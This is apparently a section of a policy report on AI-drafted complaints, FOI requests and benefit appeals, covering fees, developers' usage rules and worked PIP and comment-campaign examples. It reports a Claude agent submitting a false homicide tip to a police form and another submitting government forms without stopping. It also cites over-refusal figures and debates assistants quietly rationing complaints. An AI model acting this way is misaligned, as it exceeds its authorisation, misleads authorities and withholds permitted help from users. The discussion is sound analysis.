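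Ombudsman Western Australia's *AI in complaints* (2026) gives similar advice to agencies that receive complaints. It first notes that AI can help vulnerable people put a complaint into words. According to the guidance, it does not matter whether AI wrote the letter as long as staff can understand the problem. If they can't, they should phone or write and ask the person to explain it in their own words. The ombudsman's own complaint form now begins with the same request.

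The guidelines also include a prompt that agencies can offer complainants for generating a simple, clear complaint in their own voice, with gaps for what happened and what they want. This could prevent a long letter with almost no effort from either side, and people who find writing difficult can still use an assistant.

Asking people for their own words can be hard on those who used AI because they struggle to write in English. A phone call helps only some of them. Staff may also wrongly accuse someone of using AI, since the signs the ombudsman lists, such as formal language and long sentences, are common in letters by lawyers and careful amateurs. An officer can avoid this by asking about the unclear point without mentioning AI.

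Neither the ICO nor the ombudsman appears to have published figures showing whether their advice made requests or complaints shorter.

### Australia's abandoned fees

In September 2025, the Australian government introduced a freedom of information (FOI) bill that would have allowed application fees, required applicants to give their full name, and let agencies refuse requests that would take more than 40 hours to process. According to the Parliament of Australia's *Key issues*, a chapter of a committee's report on the bill, agencies received 43,456 requests in 2024–25, 25% more than the year before, and ministers wanted to deter frivolous ones. Officials hoped that requiring names would discourage anonymous abuse of staff and perhaps the inappropriate use of AI.

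The evidence about AI was limited. An official from the Attorney-General's Department told the committee that some agencies were getting long and confusing requests written with AI, but the law does not require agencies to record such cases. She also cited thousands of automated requests in the United States, including some around the 2020 election, two years before ChatGPT came out. The most striking Australian example was eSafety, the online safety regulator, where requests rose by 2,288% in a year. eSafety attributed many of these requests to a campaign to divert its resources, and most came through a website set up after a legal dispute.

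The government did not publish the amount of the fee, but the inquiry discussed a figure of about A$50, in line with the A$30 to A$57.65 that most Australian states and territories charge. People asking for their own personal information would have paid nothing, and others could have asked for a waiver for financial hardship. Since 74% of requests were for personal information, the fee would have applied to about 11,300 requests a year and, at A$50 each, raised at most A$565,000. Public servants spent more than a million hours on FOI in 2023–24, so the fee could have saved significant money only by deterring people from making requests.

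The Australian Lawyers Alliance argued that a proposed A$50 fee for each freedom of information (FOI) request would deter the wrong requesters. Foreign governments and large companies can easily pay A$50, but a small news outlet that makes 100 requests a year would owe A$5,000. The hardship waiver would not have removed the burden entirely, because applying for it takes effort. The fee would also have encouraged people to combine several questions into one long request, making work harder for overloaded FOI officers.

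The 40-hour limit would have dealt with length directly. Based on the government's figures, an average request took about 29 hours in 2023–24, so a request could have exceeded the limit without being extraordinary. The Law Council of Australia pointed out that processing time also depends on how well an agency keeps its records. A disorganised agency needs longer to find documents, so it could refuse more requests.

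Britain already has a limit of this kind, which may be one reason the ICO could leave the law unchanged. Central government's limit is £600, which allows 24 hours of work at the fixed rate of £25 an hour. This is less than Australia proposed, but the two limits are not directly comparable because the British one covers finding and extracting the information, not deciding what to withhold.

Requiring applicants to give their names would have protected staff from anonymous threats, but media and human rights groups feared it would silence whistleblowers. The government partly gave way in November 2025. Applicants would still have had to name themselves, but someone applying on another person's behalf would have had to name that person only if the request concerned personal or business information.

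The House of Representatives passed the bill on 6 November 2025, but the government withdrew it from the Senate on 5 March 2026 (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025). Independents, Liberals and Greens had planned to defeat it the following week, according to the Justice and Equity Centre, which opposed it (*The Albanese Government kills off its own FOI secrecy bill*, 2026). Senator Gallagher said the bill was meant to modernise the process, save time and money, and protect public servants from abuse (quoted in Pane, *FOI Amendment Bill withdrawn*). Its failure shows that fees can be politically damaging, but Australia has no new evidence on whether they would have reduced AI-written requests.

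### Capacity to read more

RadicalxChange, a group that campaigns for new forms of democratic participation, argues that governments should build the capacity to handle more submissions instead of making them harder to send. It gives the example of a go-kart track in Sydney that risked losing its lease. The operators appealed for support on social media, and people using AI helped to send the city council 3,682 submissions. The previous record for a development application was 800. The operators boasted that staff would need 45 days to read all 345,000 words. But the submissions averaged 94 words, and at 200 words a minute one person could read them all in about four working days. Checking and answering them would take longer, but the workload was still more manageable than the operators suggested.

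RadicalxChange proposes that five to ten volunteer US congressional offices try software that groups people by their views and looks for positions that otherwise opposed groups share. Ten thousand letters with the same message would count as one view, so sending more would gain nothing. Somebody could still use AI to invent constituents with varied opinions who agree on one point. To counter this, RadicalxChange suggests checking where messages come from, which brings back some of the friction it wants to avoid.

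Such software works for opinions about a bill or a go-kart track. It is of little use for casework or appeals, because a person whose pension is late needs a decision even if nobody else has the same problem.

### Fixing the decisions that cause complaints

An agency can also reduce the number of complaints by removing the reasons for them. In Australia, several departments and outside experts told the FOI inquiry that people should be able to get their own records without an FOI request. Requests for personal records make up 74% of all FOI requests, so a simpler route for them could relieve FOI staff far more than a fee on the other 26%. Someone would still have to check the files, which average about 175 pages per request at the Department of Home Affairs, but applicants would not have to use a procedure designed for disclosure to the public.

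The National Consumer Law Center argues that the CFPB should make the credit bureaus investigate disputes properly, according to Consumer Finance Monitor. The three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025. If they had granted half of that relief when consumers first disputed the entries, the CFPB might have received about a million fewer complaints, twice the number that companies returned for suspected fraud or unauthorised third parties. The comparison is rough because some of the relief was undeserved, but granting so much relief after complaints suggests that the initial dispute process often fails. The CFPB also found that the bureaus, like some consumers, used templates, sending some near-identical replies more than 1,000 times each.

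About 65% of British appeals over personal independence payment succeed. Some succeed because of evidence that the Department for Work and Pensions did not have when it made its decision, so better decisions would not prevent all of these appeals. Asking for that evidence earlier might prevent some of them.

In the hypothetical appeals office described earlier, appeals rose from 4,000 to 9,000 when AI assistants cut the cost of filing from £600 to £100. A £500 fee would bring the number back to 4,000, but 5,000 people with grounds to appeal would get nothing. If the department instead got half of the 10,000 disputed decisions right the first time, only 4,500 people would appeal. Handling these appeals would take 13,500 of the office's 15,000 staff hours, and 5,000 more people would already have what they were owed.

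Better decisions would not make appeals shorter. If longer letters raised the time per appeal from three hours to six, those 4,500 appeals would take 27,000 hours and overload the office again. The office would also need a structured form, or a prompt like the Western Australian ombudsman's, to keep letters short.

The office that receives complaints often has no power over the decisions that caused them. A tribunal does not control how a benefits department assesses claims, and the department may not pay the full cost of the appeals it loses. A government could charge departments for each appeal they lose, which would give them a reason to improve without burdening claimants. Departments would also need to know which mistakes are most common, and staff could learn this by reading complaints for patterns as well as to close each case.

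## How an assistant should act when a user contests an institution

Governments set fees, forms and staffing levels, but the companies that build AI assistants also influence how many complaints arrive and how good they are. These companies decide whether an assistant will draft an appeal, warn the user about a weak case or submit the appeal itself. Anthropic and OpenAI have published rules on these matters. The rules are clear about fake comments and forged identities, but less clear about the most common situation, one person seeking help with one dispute.

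### Developers' rules on advice and drafting

Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec describe how the companies' models should behave, while each company's usage policies set out what customers may do with them. The models do not always behave as described. OpenAI acknowledged in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that its public models did not yet fully match the Spec.

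Anthropic and OpenAI both want their models to help people assert their rights. In its constitution (January 2026), Anthropic asks Claude to give frank advice that fits the person's situation, and treats needless refusal as a real downside. An example in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) comes close to a benefit dispute. A user asks how to copy a doctor's signature so that an insurer will approve a claim faster. OpenAI recommends a reply that refuses to help with the forgery but offers to explain how to appeal and where to find a patient advocate, and it counts a bare refusal as a violation.

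On legal questions, OpenAI's Model Spec tells models to give information "without providing definitive advice" that a licensed professional should give, and to add a short disclaimer. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have also banned "building or offering AI tools" that give other people tailored advice requiring a licence, unless a licensed professional is involved. An earlier version, quoted in Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice*, banned the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license". A tenant asking about her own eviction might have seemed to break that rule. The new wording appears to cover a company that sells an AI eviction adviser, but not the tenant.

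Anthropic's *Usage Policy* treats it as high risk to use AI to advise someone on their legal rights in a specific matter or to prepare legal documents for them to sign or file. In both cases, a qualified person must review the output before the individual receives it, and the individual must be told that AI was involved. The policy exempts general explanations of the law and help with understanding a decision that a qualified person has already made.

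These requirements suit an advice charity that uses Claude to write to its clients, but Anthropic does not explain how they apply to a claimant who asks Claude about her own appeal. Read literally, the policy would require her to find a qualified reviewer, and she may be using Claude because she could not find one. This requirement would also conflict with the frank, personal advice that the constitution says Claude should give. The policy probably covers only people who pass Claude's output on to others, because it also requires them to disclose the use of AI, and someone talking to Claude already knows she is using it.

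### Developers' rules on campaigns and on acting alone

Both companies ban impersonation. Anthropic also bans misleading people about how widely a view is held, hiding who sponsors messages to officials, and sending officials automated messages "at scale that conceal their artificial origin".

OpenAI bans political campaigning and lobbying. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* define campaigning as large-scale messaging for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure. The banned uses include fake comments, fake voter letters and individualised campaign messages, even if a person reviews each message before it goes out. The policy allows helping someone draft a speech that they will give themselves.

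The article does not define lobbying. A parent who asks her councillor to vote against closing a library is lobbying in the ordinary sense, but OpenAI is unlikely to want to stop her. It probably wants to stop a trade association from generating 10,000 letters. Many uses fall between these, such as helping a residents' group write to every member of a planning committee.

The Model Spec separately bans content designed to manipulate the political views of particular people or demographic groups. OpenAI gives the example of a letter that plays on a neighbour's insecurities to turn him against the mayor. A letter to a legislator is also meant to influence one person's political views, but if it argues openly about a bill, it is not manipulation in the usual sense, and the ban should not affect it.

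For assistants that act online, OpenAI requires the user and the assistant to agree on what the assistant may do, what it may spend or disclose, when it must ask and when it must stop. The assistant may not go beyond this agreement even if that seems to be in the user's interest. OpenAI's usage policies also require a human to review automated submissions that materially affect someone's rights in areas such as law, migration and essential government services. An appeal against a refused benefit clearly qualifies. OpenAI does not specify who must do the review, so presumably the claimant can.

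Anthropic's constitution likewise tells Claude to stay within what people have authorised and to take special care before actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's usage policy holds users responsible for what their agents do and bans bypassing the restrictions of other online services. The ban seems to cover bypassing the tests that a benefits website uses to keep out bots, even if the user is entitled to file.

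### Should the assistant take the user's side?

One view is that an assistant should be a loyal advocate. A government department has trained staff, lawyers and its own records, while most claimants have no one to help them, and many never challenge a refusal. An advocate would look for the best argument, point out the department's mistakes and encourage a hesitant person with a good case.

Even a human lawyer's loyalty to a client has limits. The lawyer may not mislead a court and should tell the client when a case is weak. Suppose a man who can walk about 100 metres asks an assistant for help with a claim for personal independence payment (PIP), the British disability benefit. That distance earns him 4 points, but he would get 12 if he could not walk more than 20 metres. An assistant that exaggerated his difficulty to get 12 would expose him to an accusation of fraud. An assistant also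 serves a user badly if it keeps producing arguments because the user enjoys reading them, since the official may miss the one good argument.

A second view is that the assistant should be a neutral helper. It would explain the rules, describe the arguments on both sides and draft what the user asks for, without urging the user to do anything. This approach works equally well for a tenant and a landlord. It also keeps the developer out of political disputes about how generous a benefit should be.

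A strictly neutral assistant can fail people who do not know what to ask. If a user asks only what a refusal letter means, the assistant could explain it accurately without mentioning that the user has nine days left to challenge the refusal. To be useful, it has to volunteer the deadline, the right to challenge and anything the user could lose by doing so. Neutrality also should not stop it from pointing out when the department has applied the wrong rule.

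On the third view, the assistant should also consider the burden on a service that other people need. One assistant may serve millions of users, so its habits have the effect of a policy. If it adds an unnecessary page to 100,000 letters and each page takes two minutes to read, officials spend more than 3,300 extra hours reading, about a year's work for two full-time staff. Other claimants in the queue then wait longer.

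The main objection is that an assistant which rations complaints sides with the institution. The institution, or the government that funds it, chose the staffing level and may have made the mistake the user is complaining about. The assistant has only the user's account and would have to guess which complaints deserve an official's time. It would probably discourage people who describe their problems modestly, while confident people would ignore it. Users might never find out that it had held back. A developer that sells to governments would also have a commercial reason to limit the number of complaints its customers receive.

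OpenAI has its own reason to reject rationing. In its article on the Model Spec, it says it does not want models to pursue the benefit of humanity on their own initiative. Training them to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society would, it says, mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". But in the Spec itself, OpenAI asks models to prefer approaches that cause little disruption to users and "non-users", and an official who has to read the letter is a non-user.

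The two principles are compatible if the burden affects how the assistant helps but not whether it helps. A short letter to the right office, with one clear request and no duplicates, saves an official's time and makes the user's point easier to find. In the hypothetical appeals office described earlier, shorter letters would halve the hours needed without anyone giving up an appeal. The assistant also doesn't need to suggest a complaint to an annoyed user when an apology or a phone call would get them what they want.

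A conflict remains when the user's purpose is to burden the institution. If a man says he will send the council an information request every day until it drops his parking fine, the assistant can refuse to help with the requests and offer to help him contest the fine. It should judge by his stated purpose rather than the number of requests, because someone with twelve separate problems may need twelve letters. If a user simply has a weak case, with perhaps a 10% chance of winning, the assistant should tell her so plainly and let her decide whether to go ahead.

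### How accurately and evenly assistants help

These roles all depend on the assistant being right. In the CitizenQuery tests described earlier, models' answers about British government services were usually good but sometimes badly wrong. Governments' own chatbots can also be wrong. In March 2024, the news outlet The Markup found that New York City's chatbot for businesses wrongly told landlords they could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. That chatbot ran on models that are now far out of date.

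Testing an assistant on single questions does not show whether it can take a case from the decision letter to the filed appeal, where an early mistake can spoil every later step. *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,304 papers on tests of AI agents. It found no test that met all of its criteria, which were to use realistic public-sector tasks, link those tasks into a process, and report cost and fairness as well as success. The paper was written for agencies that want to use agents themselves, but claimants also cannot look up which assistant is best at handling an appeal.

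Fairness matters because people who struggle with official English have the most to gain from help. In 2024 Elinor Poole-Dayan and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology gave models general-knowledge questions with short descriptions of the person asking. Claude 3 Opus refused nearly 11% of questions from users described as less educated, non-native English speakers, compared with 3.6% with no description. The questions were not about benefits, and Anthropic has since replaced that model several times. Researchers could run a more relevant test by asking current models the same benefit questions in several languages and at several levels of English, then comparing the answers with the official rules.

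Political topics can also make assistants too cautious. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes about 4,100 simulated sessions that another AI model checked for eight kinds of misleading behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved on its predecessor in seven. The exception was dodging sensitive political and social questions or answering them too cautiously, which it did slightly more often than most recent Claude models. A person who complains about a benefit cut may be criticising government policy as well as the decision itself, and an overly cautious assistant could weaken their complaint.

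Refusing too little is also a risk. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports a test with 300 harmful requests about elections and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all of them and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8%, or all but about one. In longer conversations that simulated influence operations, the rates were 94% and 90%. An organiser who is refused can try again, so a model that fails even occasionally gives limited protection. The tests were about elections, and the models might do better or worse with comments on a regulation.

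### Invented law and advice for users

Like some tribunals, the UK's Financial Ombudsman Service has warned about invented law. In *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*, an article for the consumer group Which?, Lipson reports that up to a third of a sample of recent complaints appeared to be written by AI or with a lot of help from it. Some people answered a six-page provisional decision with more than 200 pages. The ombudsman's chief operating officer, Marc Harris, said that checking such material delayed decisions for everyone.

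Harris also said that AI could help people explain their complaints, particularly some vulnerable and neurodivergent customers, and that the problem was not yet major for the sector. In extreme cases, the long, error-filled submissions came from claims management companies and solicitors, who were charging customers for them. Better advice to the public would not stop paid representatives from sending such submissions.

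Which? advises people to learn their rights from a reliable source, give the chatbot a timeline of events and check the result for accuracy, length and tone. This is sensible, but Lipson's sample prompt tells the chatbot to write that the bank "has broken" the rules on refunding fraud victims, which cover only some kinds of fraud. A user would be safer asking first whether the rules apply, and asking for a letter only if they do.

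For freedom of information requests, the Information Commissioner's Office advises people to check that AI has not changed what they are asking for, cited the wrong law or chosen the wrong authority. According to mySociety, the office also warns that a complicated, inaccurate request makes it harder to help if the requester later complains. An assistant could help check that it has not changed the request by asking the user to confirm a one-sentence summary.

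Using AI to interpret a reply can also lead to mistakes. Ombudsman Western Australia suggests that agencies tell complainants, where relevant, that AI may have misread the agency's answer. Users can reduce this risk by giving the assistant the whole letter, including the pages that look like standard text, which often contain the deadline.

### DoNotPay and the false police tip

The US Federal Trade Commission's action against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer", was about what a company may promise. Besides the lack of testing mentioned earlier, the commission alleged that DoNotPay had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal documents. The final order, in February 2025, required the company to tell people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023 about the service's limits. It also barred the company from claiming, without evidence, that the service could replace a professional.

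The DoNotPay case means that a company advertising an assistant that wins appeals in the United States needs evidence for that claim. DoNotPay settled, so no court decided whether the allegations were true, and the case does not show how often its letters failed.

In a different failure, on 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, falsely indicated on a Philadelphia police website form that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anderson (2026), in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, reports that the model's task was to make up example tasks on randomly selected webpages and carry them out. In a separate incident, a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped first.

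Philadelphia police marked the model's false homicide tip as spam. Anthropic told them about it on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the delay unacceptable, according to Associated Press' *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). In its own account, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic called the impact of such incidents minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

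The incident shows that a model can treat a real government form as an exercise. It doesn't show how often assistants file things that people did not want, because no user with a grievance was involved. In the Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to assume that their actions have real effects even when they are probably in a test. That rule helps only if the model follows it, but software that blocks the submit button until the user approves would prevent the mistake even if the model misunderstood the situation.

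### A refused disability benefit

Suppose a British woman with severe arthritis gets a letter dated 3 November refusing her Personal Independence Payment (PIP). On 24 November she uploads it to an assistant and asks what it means.

The assistant should start with the deadline. She normally has one month from the date of the letter to ask for a reconsideration, which leaves nine days. She can ask by phone or in writing and send evidence later. If she misses the deadline, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) may still accept a request within 13 months of the decision, but only if she has a good reason for the delay.

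Next, the assistant should compare the letter with the legal criteria. She needs 8 points for the daily living part of PIP, and the letter gives her 6. Difficulties normally count only if they affect her on more than half the days. She counts as able to do something only if she can do it safely, to an acceptable standard, as often as she needs to and in a reasonable time.

The assistant then needs to get the facts from her. It should ask open questions, such as what happens when she takes a bath and how often. If it first told her that help counts only if she gets it on at least four days a week, she might adjust her answer without meaning to. She is entitled to know the rule, so the assistant should explain it once she has answered. She says that her husband lifts her out of the bath about five days a week, and that she always uses a raised toilet seat, which nobody asked about at the assessment.

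| Activity | Points in the letter | Points if DWP accepts her account |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing food | 2 | 2 |
| Washing and bathing | 2 | 3 |
| Using the toilet | 0 | 2 |
| Dressing | 2 | 2 |
| Total (8 needed) | 6 | 9 |

She might have written mostly about the bath, because it upsets her more. But on its own, help with the bath would bring her to only 7 points, while the toilet seat would bring her to 8. An assistant that knows the criteria can tell her to cover the seat in the letter.

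The assistant should also say what evidence is missing. The occupational therapist who supplied the seat could confirm that she needs it, and her husband could write a short statement about the bath. She can ask DWP for the assessor's report to see what the assessor recorded about both. If her medical records describe her as independent at home, addressing that now is better than waiting for DWP to raise it. The assistant must not invent plausible details to fill any gaps.

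The draft can be short:

> I disagree with your decision of 3 November and ask you to reconsider it. You gave me no points for using the toilet, but I use a raised seat every time because I cannot get up without it. You gave me 2 points for washing, but on about five days a week my husband has to lift me out of the bath. I enclose a letter from my occupational therapist. My husband's statement will follow by 10 December.

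This letter needs no legal citations, because the official already has the criteria. If a later appeal needs one, the assistant should link to the official text and quote the words the appeal relies on, so that she or an adviser can check that the rule exists, is still in force and supports her point. The assistant should leave out anything it cannot find in an official source.

She will want to know her chances. The PIP figures from Rizzotti and Tomlinson imply that about a quarter of reconsiderations changed the decision in 2025–26, and 65% of appeals succeeded. Someone willing to go as far as the tribunal would then have about a 74% chance overall. The assistant should not promise her 74%, because people who carry on probably have better cases than those who stop. It could tell her that she has a reasonable case, that DWP will probably refuse the reconsideration anyway, and that a refusal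 would not mean an appeal was hopeless. She has no award to lose, but the assistant should warn anyone who already has one that a review could reduce it.

The assistant should name a free service, such as Citizens Advice, because a general suggestion to seek legal advice would not help her much. It should also prepare a one-page summary for her to take along. Human advice matters most if DWP alleges fraud, demands money back or doubts what she has told it. Waiting for an appointment does not extend the deadline, so she should send the request first if the adviser cannot see her before 3 December.

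If the assistant can file the request itself, it should first show her the final text, the attachments and the official address, and ask for permission. Her approval covers only this request, not an appeal several months later. The assistant must also be careful where it sends her data. In a similar example in the Model Spec, a web page offers to check a user's eligibility for a tax credit if the assistant sends it the user's social security number, and OpenAI wants the assistant to look for a more trustworthy source instead. After filing, the assistant should save the confirmation. It should tell her immediately if the website blocks it, so that she can phone DWP in time.

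### An organiser with 5,000 names

Suppose a US agency proposes a rule on how airlines must handle wheelchairs, and a disability group with 5,000 members supports it. One organiser uploads the membership list and asks an assistant for 5,000 comments, each worded differently and signed with a different member's name. Another organiser asks for a guide that members can adapt.

The assistant should refuse the first request, even though the cause may be good and most members probably agree with it. Nobody on the list has approved a comment. The different wording would mainly hide that one person wrote them all, and both companies' bans on impersonation and fake activity apply. To make 5,000 comments look individual, the assistant would also have to invent experiences, such as a chair that an airline broke in Denver. The agency might then base part of the rule on damage that never happened.

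The assistant can offer the first organiser a single comment from the group, signed by every member who agrees to it. The signatures show how much support the group has, and the agency can read the comment in minutes. Reading 5,000 separate comments at two minutes each would take about 167 hours.

For the second organiser, the assistant can write a guide that explains the proposal, the deadline and how to comment. The most useful part would be a list of questions that only members can answer: when an airline damaged their chair, what the repair cost and how long they were without it. The guide should name the group and anyone who paid for the campaign, and tell members that they are free to disagree.

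If 4% of members respond, about the rate that CiviClick's figures imply for its Southern California campaign, the agency will get 200 comments instead of 5,000. The campaign will look smaller, but the agency could learn something new from even a few repair bills.

Some requests fall between these two.

| Request to the assistant | Has each person named approved the text? | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
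| 5,000 varied comments under names from a list | No | Refuse, and offer a joint comment |
| The same, after members ticked a box without seeing the text | No | Refuse until each member can read, change or reject their comment |
| One joint comment, signed by members who have read it | Yes | Help |
| A guide with background and questions | Yes, because members write their own | Help |
| One member's comment, based on the guide and her own experience | Yes, once she has read it | Help |

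The guide is clearly acceptable under Anthropic's rules as long as it does not hide who is behind the campaign. It is less clear whether OpenAI's rules allow it. Supporting a regulation is not campaigning as OpenAI defines it, but it could count as lobbying, which OpenAI does not define. Banning such guides would do little to stop fraud and would make it harder for small groups without professional staff to take part.

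A dishonest organiser can also get round a refusal by asking for one comment at a time and presenting each as their own. The assistant cannot detect this within a single conversation. In the Model Spec, OpenAI notes that misuse such as spam is difficult to prevent through the model's behaviour, because it depends on what people do with the text afterwards. OpenAI therefore relies mainly on monitoring, which can reveal that one account has produced hundreds of similar comments but might also flag 200 members who are honestly using the same guide. The agency, unlike the developer, can write to the people named and ask whether they sent the comment.
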